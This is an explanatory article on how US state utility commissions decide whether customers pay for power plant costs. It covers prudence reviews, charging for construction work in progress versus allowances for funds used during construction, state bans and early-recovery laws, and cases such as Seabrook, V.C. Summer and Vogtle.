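# How US state utility commissions refused to let customers pay for nuclear plant costs

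## How customers' bills pay for a power plant

In the 1980s, US state regulators refused on a large scale to let electric companies charge customers for money spent on power plants, including nuclear reactors. An American electric company with a local monopoly cannot set its own prices. A state public utility commission (called a public service commission in some states) decides which of the company's costs customers must cover. When the commission refuses to include a cost, which regulators call a disallowance, the company's shareholders bear it. The disallowances of the 1980s bear on whether a state can slow a technology without banning it, by deciding who pays for it.

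Most Americans buy their electricity from an investor-owned utility, a company owned by shareholders. Almost 3,000 utilities distributed power in 2017, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017* (2019). Public bodies and cooperatives ran some of them, but the investor-owned utilities tended to be very large. Utilities owned by their consumers mostly regulate themselves, so the commissions' decisions about nuclear costs mainly affected investor-owned ones.

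Lazar (2016) explains the economic reason for the monopoly in *Electricity Regulation in the US*. One company can often supply a whole area more cheaply than several could, so competition would leave a single company free to overcharge. The state therefore controls the price. In return for its monopoly, the utility accepts a duty to serve anyone who asks for power and can pay the approved rate. Because it can't turn these customers away, it has to build power plants before the demand arrives.

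People in the industry often call this exchange a "regulatory compact", in which the government promises to cover the costs of serving the public. Lazar cautions that the compact is not a binding agreement. The Supreme Court did not adopt the idea in any of its main utility cases from 1877 to 1989, and several regulated utilities have gone bankrupt because the revenue their commissions allowed did not cover what they owed.

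### The revenue requirement

A utility that wants higher rates opens a rate case. It submits its costs for a test year, a twelve-month period in the past or the near future. The other parties, consumer advocates often among them, bring their own expert witnesses, and the commissioners (whom voters elect in some states and politicians appoint in others) settle the figures. Those figures go into a formula that is nearly the same everywhere:

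**revenue requirement = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)**

The revenue requirement is the amount a utility may collect from customers in a year. It covers operating costs (including fuel, wages and repairs), depreciation, taxes and an allowed return on the rate base. Dividing the revenue requirement by expected sales gives the average price of a unit of electricity. The rate base is the money invested in plant and equipment, minus the depreciation customers have already paid, with some smaller adjustments. The allowed return is a percentage that combines interest for lenders with profit for shareholders. In an example from the Institute of Public Utilities' *Handout on Revenue Requirements and RB/ROR* (2017), a utility has a rate base of 300, half from lenders at 8 percent and half from shareholders at 10 percent, so its allowed return is 9 percent, or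 27. Adding 37 of operating costs, 8 of depreciation and 14 of taxes brings the revenue requirement to 86. The handout describes the 9 percent as authorized but "not guaranteed", since the utility will earn less if its costs are higher or its sales lower than expected.

Capital appears in the formula twice. Depreciation repays the investors' money over the life of the plant (the return *of* capital), and the allowed return compensates them for having that money tied up (the return *on* capital). Suppose a plant costs $2 billion, the commission allows a 10 percent return, and the utility depreciates the plant in equal steps over 40 years. In the first year, customers pay $50 million for depreciation and $200 million for the return. If the commission disallows $500 million of the cost, those amounts fall to $37.5 million and $150 million.

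| First year | Full recovery | $500 million disallowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate base | $2,000 million | $1,500 million |
| Return on capital (10%) | $200 million | $150 million |
| Return of capital (1/40) | $50 million | $37.5 million |
| Capital charges to customers | $250 million | $187.5 million |

The disallowance cuts customers' bills by $62.5 million in the first year. The saving shrinks a little every year, because depreciation would have reduced the rate base anyway, but it totals about $1.5 billion over 40 years. Discounted at 10 percent, the payments the utility loses are worth $500 million on the day the plant opens, the same amount as the disallowed spending.

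Refusing a quarter of the plant's cost cuts shareholders' profit by more than a quarter, because lenders are owed the same interest whatever the commission decides. If lenders put up half of the $2 billion at 8 percent and shareholders put up the other half, expecting 12 percent, the interest is $80 million a year. Shareholders would have received the remaining $120 million of the original $200 million return, but they get only $70 million of the reduced $150 million. Their first-year profit on the plant falls by more than 40 percent, not counting the capital they will never recover.

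### The two tests for letting a cost in

The prudence test is one of two long-standing tests that commissions use to decide what enters the rate base. Commissions judge whether each of the utility's decisions was reasonable, given what managers knew or could have known at the time. A reasonable decision passes even if it later turns out badly.

The used-and-useful test concerns the property itself. Lazar defines a plant as "used" if it is actually providing service, and "useful" if costs would be higher or service worse without it. A reactor that the utility abandons halfway through construction fails this test, even if its managers were careful.

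States combine the tests in different ways, and the choice greatly affects what customers pay. *The Pig in the Python Revisited* (Baumol and Sidak, 2020) describes a "belt-and-suspenders" rule in some states, under which an investment has to pass both tests. Pennsylvania's statute keeps the cost of building a power plant out of rates until the plant is in useful service. Yet Pennsylvania also let utilities recover some prudent spending on plants that would never run. The utilities got that capital back over time but earned no return on it. If the $500 million in the invented example were treated this way, customers would pay the $12.5 million of yearly depreciation but not the $50 million of first-year profit and interest.

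### Why a utility might build too much

The formula pays a return on capital but not on fuel or purchased power, which the utility ordinarily recovers at cost. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out that a utility can therefore gain by owning more plant than it needs, if the commission allows a higher return than investors require. If investors would supply money at 8 percent and the commission allows 10, the $2 billion plant brings in $40 million more in its first year than investors required. Buying the same electricity from a neighbouring company brings in nothing extra, even if it would be cheaper for customers. The utility can also gain by choosing an expensive design over a modest one.

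The National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980) lists several conditions for the incentive to exist. The commission must base rates on a return on the rate base, and the allowed return must exceed the company's cost of new capital. The utility must expect to earn that return without long delays or disallowances, and customers must keep buying at the higher price. Most observers agreed that returns exceeded the cost of capital in the 1950s and early 1960s. By 1980, inflation had pushed up interest rates while utilities' profits on their rate base stayed flat, and commissions had begun to examine construction spending more closely. The institute therefore thought the incentive was much less likely to exist.

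Early studies disagreed about whether utilities overinvested. Leon Courville, using plant data from 1948 to 1966, estimated that overinvestment added about 12 percent to the cost of generating the nation's electricity in 1962. David Baron and Robert Taggart, using data for 1970, concluded that utilities were relying too little on fixed plant. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) provided better evidence from four decades of rate cases. It found that raising the allowed return on shareholders' money by one percentage point, relative to its true cost, led utilities to hold 3 to 4 percent more capital. It put the excess cost to consumers at about $7 billion a year, most of it from the over-generous return itself and only a small part from the additional equipment. Electric utilities put more of the extra investment into local distribution networks than into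 power plants. The incentive to overinvest therefore looks real but fairly modest, and it probably does not explain the reactor orders of the 1970s.

A bigger problem was probably that a company that expects to recover whatever it spends has little financial reason to spend carefully, even if its allowed return exactly matches its cost of capital. The National Regulatory Research Institute called this weakness central to regulating returns on plant costs, and largely unavoidable. Disallowance is an obvious remedy because it makes recovery depend on how the company behaved, but the theoretical model in a Federal Reserve article, *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry*, implies that refusing capital costs can in some circumstances strengthen the incentive to overinvest.

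### Why nuclear construction strained the system

For two decades after the Second World War, hardly anyone needed to argue about these rules. Plants took less than four years to build, and peak demand grew by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in roughly a decade. If a utility built a little too much capacity, demand soon caught up.

The strain is visible in the value of unfinished plants, known as construction work in progress (CWIP). In *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s*, Burns, Poling and colleagues (1985) compared both CWIP and yearly construction spending with the net value of all the electric plant that investor-owned utilities held.

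| Year | Construction spending in the year, as a share of net electric plant | Construction work in progress, as a share of net electric plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 11% | 8% |
| 1971 | 14% | 16% |
| 1975 | 12% | 20% |
| 1979 | 13% | 28% |
| 1983 | 12% | 36% |

Utilities' annual spending relative to their size, shown in the middle column, barely changed, but the spending took far longer to produce working plants, and more of it went into generation. Reactors finished in 1971 had taken a little under four years to build, those finished in 1978 had taken about eight, and by 1985 construction took well over ten. Unfinished work rose from $4.4 billion to $98.4 billion, all of which had to be financed. Some states let utilities start charging customers before a plant ran, while others let the financing cost build up in the plant's final price as an allowance for funds used during construction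 (AFUDC).

Burns and colleagues estimated how large a new generating unit was relative to the net plant of a typical company building one unit at a time. Before 1971 the company put about 4.5 percent of its net plant into new generation each year, so a unit that took four years to build represented 18 percent of net plant. Afterwards the yearly figure was 8.8 percent and construction took eight years, so a unit represented 70 percent. Refusing to let a company recover part of the cost of an ordinary plant would have slightly reduced its earnings in the 1960s, but by the 1980s it could threaten the company's solvency. Allowing the full cost also caused problems, because a plant of that size raised bills abruptly when it entered the rate base. Regulators called this rate shock. It led customers to use less electricity, so the same costs had to be spread over fewer sales.

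Cost estimates had become unreliable. More than two-thirds of the nuclear plants that the National Regulatory Research Institute reviewed cost over twice their first estimates. Recent coal plants had exceeded their estimates by 40 to 60 percent. Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor completed in 1977, cost 4.78 times its original estimate. Changes that federal safety regulators required, and the delays and rework they caused, made up 61 percent of its final cost.

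Assigning blame for such overruns was much harder, and a great deal of money depended on it. The institute thought outside events had forced most of the increase on utilities. It attributed perhaps 4 to 8 percent of some plants' costs to poor management, and was unsure whether companies facing these problems for the first time could fairly have been expected to do better. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, were harsher in a 1984 study that Burns and colleagues quote, tracing the major quality failures in nuclear construction to utility managements that had not kept control of their projects. They also pointed to St. Lucie 2 in Florida, where an experienced company had built a reactor under the same rules at a fairly predictable cost, in little more time than a coal plant needed. The rules alone therefore could not account for every overrun.

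After the oil embargo of 1973 drove up fuel and electricity prices, growth in peak demand fell to 1.5 percent in 1974 and 2.3 percent in 1975. Forecasters lowered their projections slowly, from 7.6 percent a year for the coming decade in 1974 to 5.2 percent in 1978, and actual growth was below the forecast in most years. Large plants made these errors expensive. As Baumol and Sidak point out, a utility cannot add capacity one kilowatt at a time, so any big new unit starts out partly idle. For example, a company with a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts might open a 1,000-megawatt reactor. If demand grows by 7 percent a year, customers will need the whole unit in under three years. If it grows by 2 percent, they will need it in a little over nine, and in the meantime the commission must decide whether they should pay for all of it.

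### The turn to large disallowances

Commissions had rarely questioned utilities' decisions before. Burns and colleagues counted nine state electric and gas cases that made significant use of the prudence test in the thirty years before 1974, and forty-two in the following ten years. Many of the most expensive reactors were still unfinished when those ten years ended.

Large-scale disallowances followed during the 1980s, raising the suspicion that commissions were taking advantage of investors who had already paid for the plants. Economists call this regulatory opportunism, and *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (Lyon and Mayo, 2005) tests whether it occurred. Commissions could act this way because a utility cannot take its money back out of a finished plant, and no contract spells out in full how the commission must treat the utility. The gaps in the contract could also let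 a utility take advantage of its customers.

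## Deciding who pays before the plant is finished

A commission has to decide whether customers will start paying for a power plant during construction, long before it can judge how well the utility built the plant. Lenders and shareholders expect a return on their money from the start, even if a reactor takes ten years to build. Customers pay that return during construction if the commission includes construction work in progress (CWIP) in the rate base. Otherwise, they pay it later as part of the plant's price, through the allowance for funds used during construction (AFUDC).

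### Paying now or paying later

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a reactor at the end of each year for ten years, and the commission allows a 10 percent return. Under CWIP, the first $100 million enters the rate base immediately, and customers pay $10 million for it in the second year. Their annual payment then rises by $10 million each year, reaching $90 million in the tenth. By the time the reactor opens, they have paid $450 million, all of it return on capital. Depreciation begins only when the plant starts operating, so the full $1 billion construction cost is still in the rate base.

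Under AFUDC, customers pay nothing for the plant during those ten years. Each year the utility adds 10 percent of the running balance to the plant's recorded cost. The first $100 million grows to $110 million by the end of the second year, when the utility spends another $100 million, bringing the balance to $210 million. A year later it is $331 million. The allowances compound, so the reactor enters service at about $1.59 billion, of which $594 million is financing cost. Customers then pay a return on the full amount and repay it through depreciation.

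Customers pay fewer total dollars under CWIP, as utilities argue. If the plant depreciates over 40 years, they pay about $3.5 billion under CWIP and $4.9 billion under AFUDC. But they pay years earlier under CWIP, and at a discount rate of 10 percent the two sets of payments are worth the same. Paying early is better for a household whose savings earn 4 percent and worse for one with credit card debt at 20 percent.

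The Congressional Budget Office's *Financial Condition of the U.S. Electric Utility Industry* (1986) reached a similar result with a more realistic case. Its hypothetical utility had a rate base of $1.5 billion and spent twelve years and $3 billion building a nuclear plant. The price of electricity started at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour and rose by the last year of construction to almost 11 cents under CWIP and 9 cents under AFUDC. When the plant opened, the AFUDC price jumped to 13 cents, while the CWIP price hardly moved. Over the plant's life, AFUDC cost consumers $500 million more if they discounted future payments at 9 percent. The difference became negligible as the discount rate approached the utility's 13 percent cost of capital.

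CWIP therefore spreads out the rate shock and gives the utility cash during construction. A utility using AFUDC reports the allowance as income but receives no cash from it in that period, and it still has to pay interest and dividends. The Congressional Budget Office noted that investors regarded such earnings as lower in quality and the company as a riskier investment. CWIP may lower the return investors demand, which would save customers money, though part of that saving comes from customers taking on risk that investors would otherwise carry.

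There is also an efficiency argument for CWIP. As spare capacity runs out, a utility has to use its less efficient plants more, so each extra unit of electricity costs more to supply. Charging a higher price during construction makes customers aware of that increase. The usual objection is that this is unfair between generations, because people who move away or die before the plant opens pay for electricity that other people will use.

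CWIP is harder to defend if the plant never opens. If the utility cancels the reactor after ten years, customers under CWIP have already paid $450 million for nothing. The commission must still decide who bears the $1 billion of construction spending, because CWIP on its own covers only the return. Under AFUDC, customers have not yet paid any of the $1.59 billion, and the commission can refuse any part of it without taking money back from the company. Ari Peskoe, an electricity law specialist at Harvard, told Grist that when utilities abandoned plants after demand growth slowed, customers who had been paying all along were not going to get that money back.

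CWIP may also make a cancellation more likely, by weakening the utility's reasons to choose projects carefully. Jonathan Kim of the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog, told the Missouri public radio station KBIA that companies using CWIP are playing with customers' money. The station's *CWIP stirs Republican energy funding debate* (2026) also quotes the utility Ameren's lobbyist, who compared CWIP to paying as you go instead of using a credit card. The Congressional Budget Office worried about the opposite bias, because commissions let utilities recover fuel costs quickly but made them wait to recover capital costs. That could push a company toward small, inefficient plants even where a large one would be cheaper in the long run.

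### What a delay adds

Now suppose the utility has spent its full $1 billion after ten years, but the reactor sits idle for another five while engineers and safety regulators argue over it. Even if the utility spends nothing more on construction, the AFUDC balance keeps growing by 10 percent a year and reaches about $2.57 billion.

| | CWIP | AFUDC |
|---|---|---|
| **Opens on time, after 10 years** | | |
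| Paid by customers before opening | $450 million | $0 |
| Price entering service | $1,000 million | $1,594 million |
| First-year capital charges | $125 million | $199 million |
| **Opens five years late** | | |
| Paid by customers before opening | $950 million | $0 |
| Price entering service | $1,000 million | $2,567 million |
| First-year capital charges | $125 million | $321 million |

The delay adds $973 million to the AFUDC price, almost as much as the utility spent on the whole reactor. In the fifteenth year, the allowance is $233 million, more than twice what the company spent in any year of construction. If a commission later decides that poor management caused the delay, it could disallow nearly a billion dollars without finding any wasted materials or defective work. Real delays usually cost more because the utility also has to keep paying staff and contractors.

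High interest rates make the effect much stronger. At 6 percent, the late reactor would cost $1.76 billion when it entered service, instead of $2.57 billion. The reactors of the early 1980s had both long delays and high interest rates, so financing made up a large part of their final cost.

Compounding also raises the cost of early mistakes. If the utility wasted the first $100 million, that money accounts for $236 million of the price of a reactor that opens on time and $380 million of the price of one that opens five years late. A commission that disallows spending must therefore decide what to do about the allowance that has built up on it.

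CWIP prevents this compounding, but customers pay $100 million a year for five more years without getting any electricity from the plant. The plant still enters service at a price of $1 billion, so it looks much cheaper when the commission reviews it. A commission that blamed the company for the delay would have to order a refund of the $500 million, if state law allowed it.

### Laws against charging for unfinished plants

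In Missouri, customers objected soon after the charges began. Union Electric started building the Callaway nuclear plant in 1975 and asked to charge customers for it during construction. According to KBIA's *Funding power plants was on the ballot 50 years ago* (2026), the commission approved charges for construction work in progress (CWIP) on the $1.5 billion project and gave two other utilities similar permission within about a year. Alberta Slavin, a consumer activist, said this made Missourians "involuntary investors". She told the commission that if customers were going to finance the plant, the company should give them the same stocks and bonds other investors received.

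Slavin's group turned to the ballot. David Newburger, a young law professor, wrote the measure with some students. It barred any electricity charge based on construction in progress, or on the cost of owning or financing property, before the property was operating and in use. Union Electric's president warned that the measure would make new plants much harder and more expensive to build. In November 1976, more than a million people voted for it and just over 600,000 voted against it. Utilities had to take the charges off customers' bills, and Union Electric's revenue fell.

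Oregon voters passed a similar measure in 1978 that kept the cost of property out of rates until it was serving customers. The dispute decided New Hampshire's race for governor that year. Hugh Gallen made charging customers for construction work in progress (CWIP) an issue and unexpectedly beat Meldrim Thomson, who had served three terms, according to a column in InDepthNH. Gallen signed a ban on CWIP charges on May 7, 1979.

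New Hampshire's ban did more than postpone payment. The New Hampshire General Court's *Public Utility Rate Base; Exclusions* bars all construction costs from rates until the project is "actually providing service to consumers", and rates may "at no time" reflect the cost of construction work that is not completed. Read literally, the statute means a utility can never charge customers for a plant it abandons, even if the decision to build it was sensible.

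The ban came while the Seabrook nuclear plant was under construction. Public Service Company of New Hampshire owned half of the plant and was paying half of its construction costs. According to the Supreme Court of New Hampshire (1980), the company had sold stock and borrowed to pay its share, using CWIP revenue to cover the dividends and interest. After the ban, it had to find that money elsewhere, and it argued that it needed CWIP or some other revenue to keep raising funds. The company went bankrupt nine years after Gallen signed the law.

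Other states were moving in the opposite direction. In 1977 North Carolina's legislature passed a law bringing CWIP into rates, but delayed its effect until July 1979. The North Carolina Center for Public Policy Research's *CWIP shifting the investment risk* (1979) urged legislators to use the remaining months to hold the debate they had skipped in 1977.

A utility can still build a reactor under a CWIP ban, as Union Electric did with the first Callaway unit, which has run since 1984. Union Electric dropped a planned second unit in 1981. A manager at Ameren, which now runs the plant, told KBIA that the reasons were slowing demand and rising borrowing costs, but added that the ban had made further nuclear construction much more difficult. About a decade ago, Ameren again proposed a second reactor and asked the legislature to allow CWIP. Michael Sykuta, an energy economist at the University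 of Missouri, said Ameren did not build the reactor because it did not get CWIP. He called such evidence anecdotal and said CWIP's effect on how much power a state produces was hard to measure.

### Approving the cost in advance

The bans made investors wait for their return without knowing whether a commission would eventually allow it. In the 2000s, several southern states tried to remove both problems so that utilities would order reactors again. South Carolina went furthest, with a law that utility attorneys drafted, according to Kirkland's *Developing Nuclear Energy with Advanced Cost Recovery*. The state House passed it by 104 votes to 6, and it took effect in May 2007 without the governor's signature.

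Under the South Carolina General Assembly's *Base Load Review Act* (2007), a utility brought its plan to the commission before starting major construction, with a schedule and a cost estimate that both included allowances for contingencies. If the commission found the decision to build prudent, it issued an order that was a "final and binding determination" that the plant was used and useful and its capital costs prudent. The commission thus applied both traditional tests before the plant was built, even though "used and useful" refers to whether a plant is serving customers. Nobody could reopen the order in a later case as long as construction stayed within the approved schedule and budget.

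The utility could then raise rates once a year to collect a return on its nuclear construction spending. It could not collect depreciation until the plant ran, and it had to stop adding AFUDC to any amount on which customers were paying a return. If the commission missed its four-month deadline for ruling on an increase, the increase counted as approved.

The utility could ask the commission to change the schedule or the estimate, so shareholders did not automatically bear costs above the budget. The commission had to agree if it found that the change did not result from the utility's imprudence. For example, if a supplier's price increase raised the expected cost from an approved $10 billion to $11 billion, the binding order would cover the full $11 billion once the commission accepted the new figure. An opponent challenging a cost had to produce initial evidence of imprudence before the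 utility had to defend it. South Carolina's law left the commission little room to ask at the end whether a sensible company would have stopped building years earlier, which a commission can do under ordinary prudence review.

Large industrial customers and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, appealed when South Carolina's utility commission approved a new budget and schedule for South Carolina Electric & Gas's nuclear project. One issue was whether the commission had to consider if finishing the project was still prudent. The state's Supreme Court upheld the commission in 2014 (*SC Energy Users Committee v. SCE&G*, Justia).

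The law also let the utility recover its capital costs and AFUDC from customers if it abandoned a plant and proved that doing so was prudent. The commission could refuse only costs that the company had imprudently failed to foresee, avoid or limit.

### What customers paid for V.C. Summer

South Carolina Electric & Gas used the law to add two reactors at its V.C. Summer plant with Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility. Construction began in March 2013 at a projected cost of $9.8 billion. Westinghouse, which was building the reactors, declared bankruptcy in 2017, and the two utilities stopped work that year after spending about $9 billion. By then, according to Kirkland, the estimated cost had risen 75 percent above the original figure.

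By then South Carolina Electric & Gas had raised its rates nine times for the project, by almost 20 percent in total. AARP South Carolina, which was campaigning for repeal, said the reactors made up 18 percent of customers' monthly bills, roughly consistent with an increase of that size. The charges continued after construction ended, and in 2025 Daniel Tait of the Energy and Policy Institute told Grist that customers were still paying, even though people had gone to jail for fraud over the project.

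Santee Cooper's customers are paying too. Its charge for the failed reactors will continue until at least 2032, according to News From The States, and affects about two million people, many of them through cooperatives that buy its power. The Base Load Review Act did not apply to Santee Cooper's own rates, because the act's definition of a utility excluded the state-owned company. But Santee Cooper has no shareholders to whom a regulator could have shifted the loss.

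State law required the utility to report on the project every quarter to the Office of Regulatory Staff, a state agency with full rights to audit it. These checks depended on honest information. In a draft of the repeal bill, the South Carolina General Assembly (2018) declared that regulators had been intentionally misled and that the project had suffered from mismanagement and flawed construction plans. An early binding approval is especially dangerous when regulators are misled, because evidence of mismanagement appears only after the commission has given up much of its power to act on it.

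The state Senate voted 43 to 0 for repeal in May 2018. The bill also defined prudence, for the first time in this setting, as "a high standard of caution, care and diligence". The Columbia Business Report (2018) said this wording would leave the commission less room for interpretation.

### Georgia's charge for financing costs

Georgia chose a more limited form of early payment. Its Nuclear Energy Financing Act of 2009 let Georgia Power charge customers for the financing costs of two new reactors at Plant Vogtle during construction. The charge began in 2011 and applied to the roughly $4.4 billion of capital cost that the commission had certified for the company. As with ordinary construction work in progress (CWIP), customers paid only a return, and the construction cost stayed out of their rates until the reactors were ready to run. The commission postponed much of the argument about that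 cost until its final Vogtle review.

Georgia Power completed the two reactors in 2023 and 2024. According to Grist, the whole project, which Georgia Power shared with other owners, finished seven years late and $17 billion over its original budget. The overruns compounded despite the early charge, because the company added the cost of financing its spending above $4.4 billion to the plant's price as AFUDC. Customers also kept paying the early charge during the years of delay, before they got the electricity.

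Georgia voters have since elected three new commissioners, in 2025 and 2026, giving Democrats control of the commission for the first time in decades. Nuclear Costs' *The High Cost of New Nuclear Power Comes Due* (2026) attributes the result mainly to Vogtle and to seven rate increases in three years. The site campaigns against new reactors, and it acknowledges that voters may also have been reacting against President Trump's policies, so the election is weak evidence of what voters thought of early charges in particular.

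### The laws of 2025 and 2026

The experience in South Carolina and Georgia did not end early recovery. Utilities expect data centers and new factories to need much more electricity, and states are competing to host small modular reactors, which are meant to be cheaper to build because factories would make most of their parts. *2024-25 State Activities in Nuclear Overview* (2025), published by the Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear, a federal program that promotes new reactors, counts 73 state laws on nuclear power in 2025, more than double the number in 2024. Most had nothing to do with rates, but Indiana, Arkansas and North Carolina gave utilities new ways to charge customers before a reactor runs.

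Indiana's law covers development costs for small modular reactors (studies, design and permits before construction). A utility can recover up to 80 percent of these costs through regular rate adjustments, even before it has the state certificate it needs to build. Senator Eric Koch, who sponsored the bill, told Nuclear News' *State legislation* (2025) that he wanted to remove what he understood to be the biggest barrier to early projects. The utility must first petition the commission. The commission can allow a return on the spending only if it finds that a return is appropriate to avoid harm to the utility and its customers, according to the law firm Taft's *Indiana enacts new laws supporting SMR manufacturing*. These conditions limit what customers can lose to part of the development budget, a small sum compared with the cost of a reactor, but they do not provide for a refund if the utility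 never builds.

Arkansas passed a broader law in March 2025. It lets utilities use a rider, a separate charge on the bill, to recover spending on new power plants and on studies of advanced nuclear technology. The commission must approve the rider, according to NARUC's *Core Sector*, a listing by the national association of state utility regulators.

North Carolina already allowed some CWIP and expanded the practice in 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *Where states stand on nuclear* reports that a utility can now collect a project's financing costs before construction ends. While the bill was in the legislature, Grist described it as covering both nuclear and natural gas plants.

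Missouri gives customers the strongest protection of these states, but it does not allow early charges for reactors. In 2025 its legislature partly reversed the 1976 ban on charging customers for unfinished plants. According to *SS#2 SB 4*, an official summary from the Missouri House of Representatives, the change applies only to new gas-fired units, and the charges are subject to refund. The permission ends in 2035 unless the commission finds good cause to extend it to 2045. If a utility cancels a plant, it must repay customers with interest.

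Senator Mike Cierpiot, a sponsor, said this clawback would deter companies from using CWIP for reactors, because a company that cancelled one after spending billions would have to give all the money back. He was probably right, as the earlier example shows. A utility that cancelled its $1 billion reactor after ten years would owe customers $594 million, which is the $450 million they had paid plus interest at 10 percent. Adding the $1 billion tied up in the useless plant gives $1.59 billion, the same amount the utility would have had at risk under AFUDC. A full clawback therefore lets the utility keep the cash-flow benefit of CWIP but returns the risk of cancellation to its shareholders.

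Supporters of nuclear power tried to extend Missouri's permission in 2026. In April, the Missouri House passed the *Missouri Nuclear Clean Power Act*, which would have covered plants of up to 600 megawatts and let the commission set the amount of CWIP. A day later, the Senate voted by a margin of one to amend a larger energy bill to ban CWIP for all nuclear plants. Cierpiot, the bill's sponsor, decided not to bring it to a final vote. The opponents included some Republicans who favor nuclear power. A lawyer for big electricity users such as Boeing and Anheuser-Busch also objected, saying early charges would drive industry to cheaper states.

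New Jersey is trying to get a reactor built without making customers take on investors' risk. In July 2026 it created a competitive process for buying at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026). Law360's *NJ Aims To Protect Ratepayers With Nuclear Power Guidelines* says the law is intended to keep the costs of nuclear projects off consumers. How well it does so will depend on the contracts, because developers will want to be paid more if they carry more of the construction risk.

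### North Carolina separates planning from building

North Carolina's commission is now deciding how much to allow under that state's wider rules. In November 2024 it approved early work on 600 megawatts of small reactors, half for 2034 and half for 2035. The utility, Duke Energy, said the approval covered the $440 million in early development costs it had requested.

On November 16, 2026, the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) extended that authority through 2028 without raising the limit. It also allowed Duke to plan for one large reactor of about 1,117 megawatts as an alternative to the 600 megawatts of small reactors it was already preparing for. The commission authorized Duke to prepare federal applications to license Westinghouse's AP1000 at two sites. Utilities used that design for the reactors they finished at Vogtle and the ones they abandoned at V.C. Summer.

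The order does not approve construction. The commission opened a nuclear docket, a formal case with its own record, and will hold a technical conference in 2027. It wants to examine reactor designs, costs, financing, the risk that construction goes wrong, and protections for customers before any decision to build. Duke must file its next long-term plan in the fall of 2027, so the commission will see updated demand forecasts before the extended spending authority runs out.

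## Reviewing whether the utility's decisions were prudent

When a power plant costs far more than planned, or never opens, the commission must work out how much of the money the utility lost through bad management. It applies the prudence test, often in a separate case that takes years. In a 1985 report written for the National Regulatory Research Institute to help commissions with these cases, Burns and colleagues argued that only a decision can be prudent or imprudent, including a failure to decide when the utility needed to. They thought people often misunderstood this, and public debate was full of phrases like "the prudence of a nuclear power plant".

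Suppose a reactor estimated at $1 billion costs $3 billion. The extra $2 billion is not by itself evidence of imprudence, because inflation and new safety rules might account for all of it. But if the utility also let pipefitters stand idle for months because it had not followed up on late drawings, the commission can find that failure imprudent and make shareholders pay what the idle months cost. Customers pay the rest of the overrun.

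### The four guidelines

Burns and colleagues drew four guidelines from recent state cases. A commission should presume that the utility acted prudently until serious evidence suggests otherwise. It should ask whether the decision was reasonable under the circumstances, avoid hindsight, and rely on a factual inquiry into the past. They thought a commission might have to follow all four for its ruling to survive in court, and that even this might not be enough because the law was still developing.

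Commissions presume that a utility's decisions were prudent, so they don't have to examine every one. This presumption goes back to a 1923 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. An accusation alone does not overcome it, but a large unexplained cost overrun might, or a federal refusal to license a reactor because of poor quality control. States disagreed about how much evidence was needed. In a 1978 Michigan case, a cost overrun alone was enough, while Florida's commission was not persuaded by evidence that similar reactors elsewhere had cost less.

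The reasonableness guideline is the ordinary prudence standard, but commissions differed in how strictly they applied it. Some expected more care with reactors than with ordinary plants because mistakes could cost customers so much. A federal administrative law judge said that a utility could not excuse careless methods by showing that the rest of the industry used them.

New York's commission rejected looser tests borrowed from corporate law, such as whether managers had abused their discretion, because those tests decide whether directors are personally liable and the commission was deciding who should pay for a mistake. Pennsylvania was more lenient. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (1988) held that the state's commission could interfere with management decisions only if it found an abuse of discretion, judged by what managers knew or should have known.

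Courts can reverse a commission that violates the ban on hindsight. At Florida's Crystal River 3 reactor, a hook failed, and a 2,000-pound test weight fell onto nuclear fuel. The state's commission found the utility imprudent for not checking the hook. Florida's Supreme Court reversed the decision because the commission had used hindsight.

The factual inquiry has to reconstruct what managers could have known at the time. Burns and colleagues said it would be improper, for instance, to feed old data into a new computer model and blame managers who lacked that model for missing what it shows. They contrasted the inquiry with an ordinary management audit, which recommends future improvements and can use hindsight freely.

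### Who has to prove what

A utility that asks for higher rates must normally prove that they are reasonable, but its decisions are presumed to have been prudent. Judge Graffeo (2011), writing for New York's highest court in *Matter of National Fuel Gas Distrib. Corp. v Public Serv. Commn*, explained that the commission's staff must first give a rational basis for inferring that the utility may have acted imprudently. The burden then shifts to the utility to show that its decision was prudent when it made it. The utility can also win by proving that the mistake added no costs, as the New York Appellate Division (1987) noted in the Shoreham case.

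The shift matters because the utility holds most of the records. Once staff have raised a serious doubt, a company that cannot explain its decision will probably lose, even if the decision was sensible. Joseph Manzi (1984), in *Consideration of Management Prudence in a Rate Case*, warned utilities that they had little hope without thorough documentation. *Prudency reviews, cash management issues emerge*, a 1985 trade article, cited Shoreham as a reason to keep cost-benefit analyses throughout construction.

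Louisiana shifts the burden similarly. The Louisiana Supreme Court justified this in *Entergy Gulf States v. Public Serv. Com'n* because a monopoly's customers cannot choose another supplier. A 1984 Kansas law went further and shifted the burden automatically if overruns exceeded 200 percent of the original estimate.

### From the first doubts to the vote

Public and political pressure over delays, cancellations and overruns set off most reviews, according to *Trends and impact of prudence challenges on operating nuclear plants*, an industry paper from 1989. The New York commission began looking into the Shoreham reactor on Long Island in 1979, as the schedule slipped and the cost rose. Mazza (1980) reported in the *Daily News* that the projected cost had just risen by $600 million to $2.2 billion. The commission promised that if it found imprudent steps, it would take their cost "off the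 rate-payers shoulders". Its order opening the investigation asked the utility to answer a list of specific questions with figures.

The staff may start with a rough cost comparison to decide whether a full audit is worthwhile. When Michigan's staff investigated the Fermi 2 reactor, they first examined whether customers needed it, then compared its cost with that of similar plants. They would have stopped there if the cost had been near or below the average, but it was higher, so they reviewed the utility's decisions. Seven investigators made more than 440 requests for information and interviewed people ranging from senior managers to site foremen.

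Auditors check whether senior managers received accurate reports, whether schedules were realistic, and whether anyone responded when work fell behind. They also examine how the utility chose its suppliers and whether its contracts gave those suppliers a reason to control costs. Manzi, who handled contract disputes for a consulting firm, told utilities to also expect questions about postponement, including whether they had considered falling demand and buying power elsewhere.

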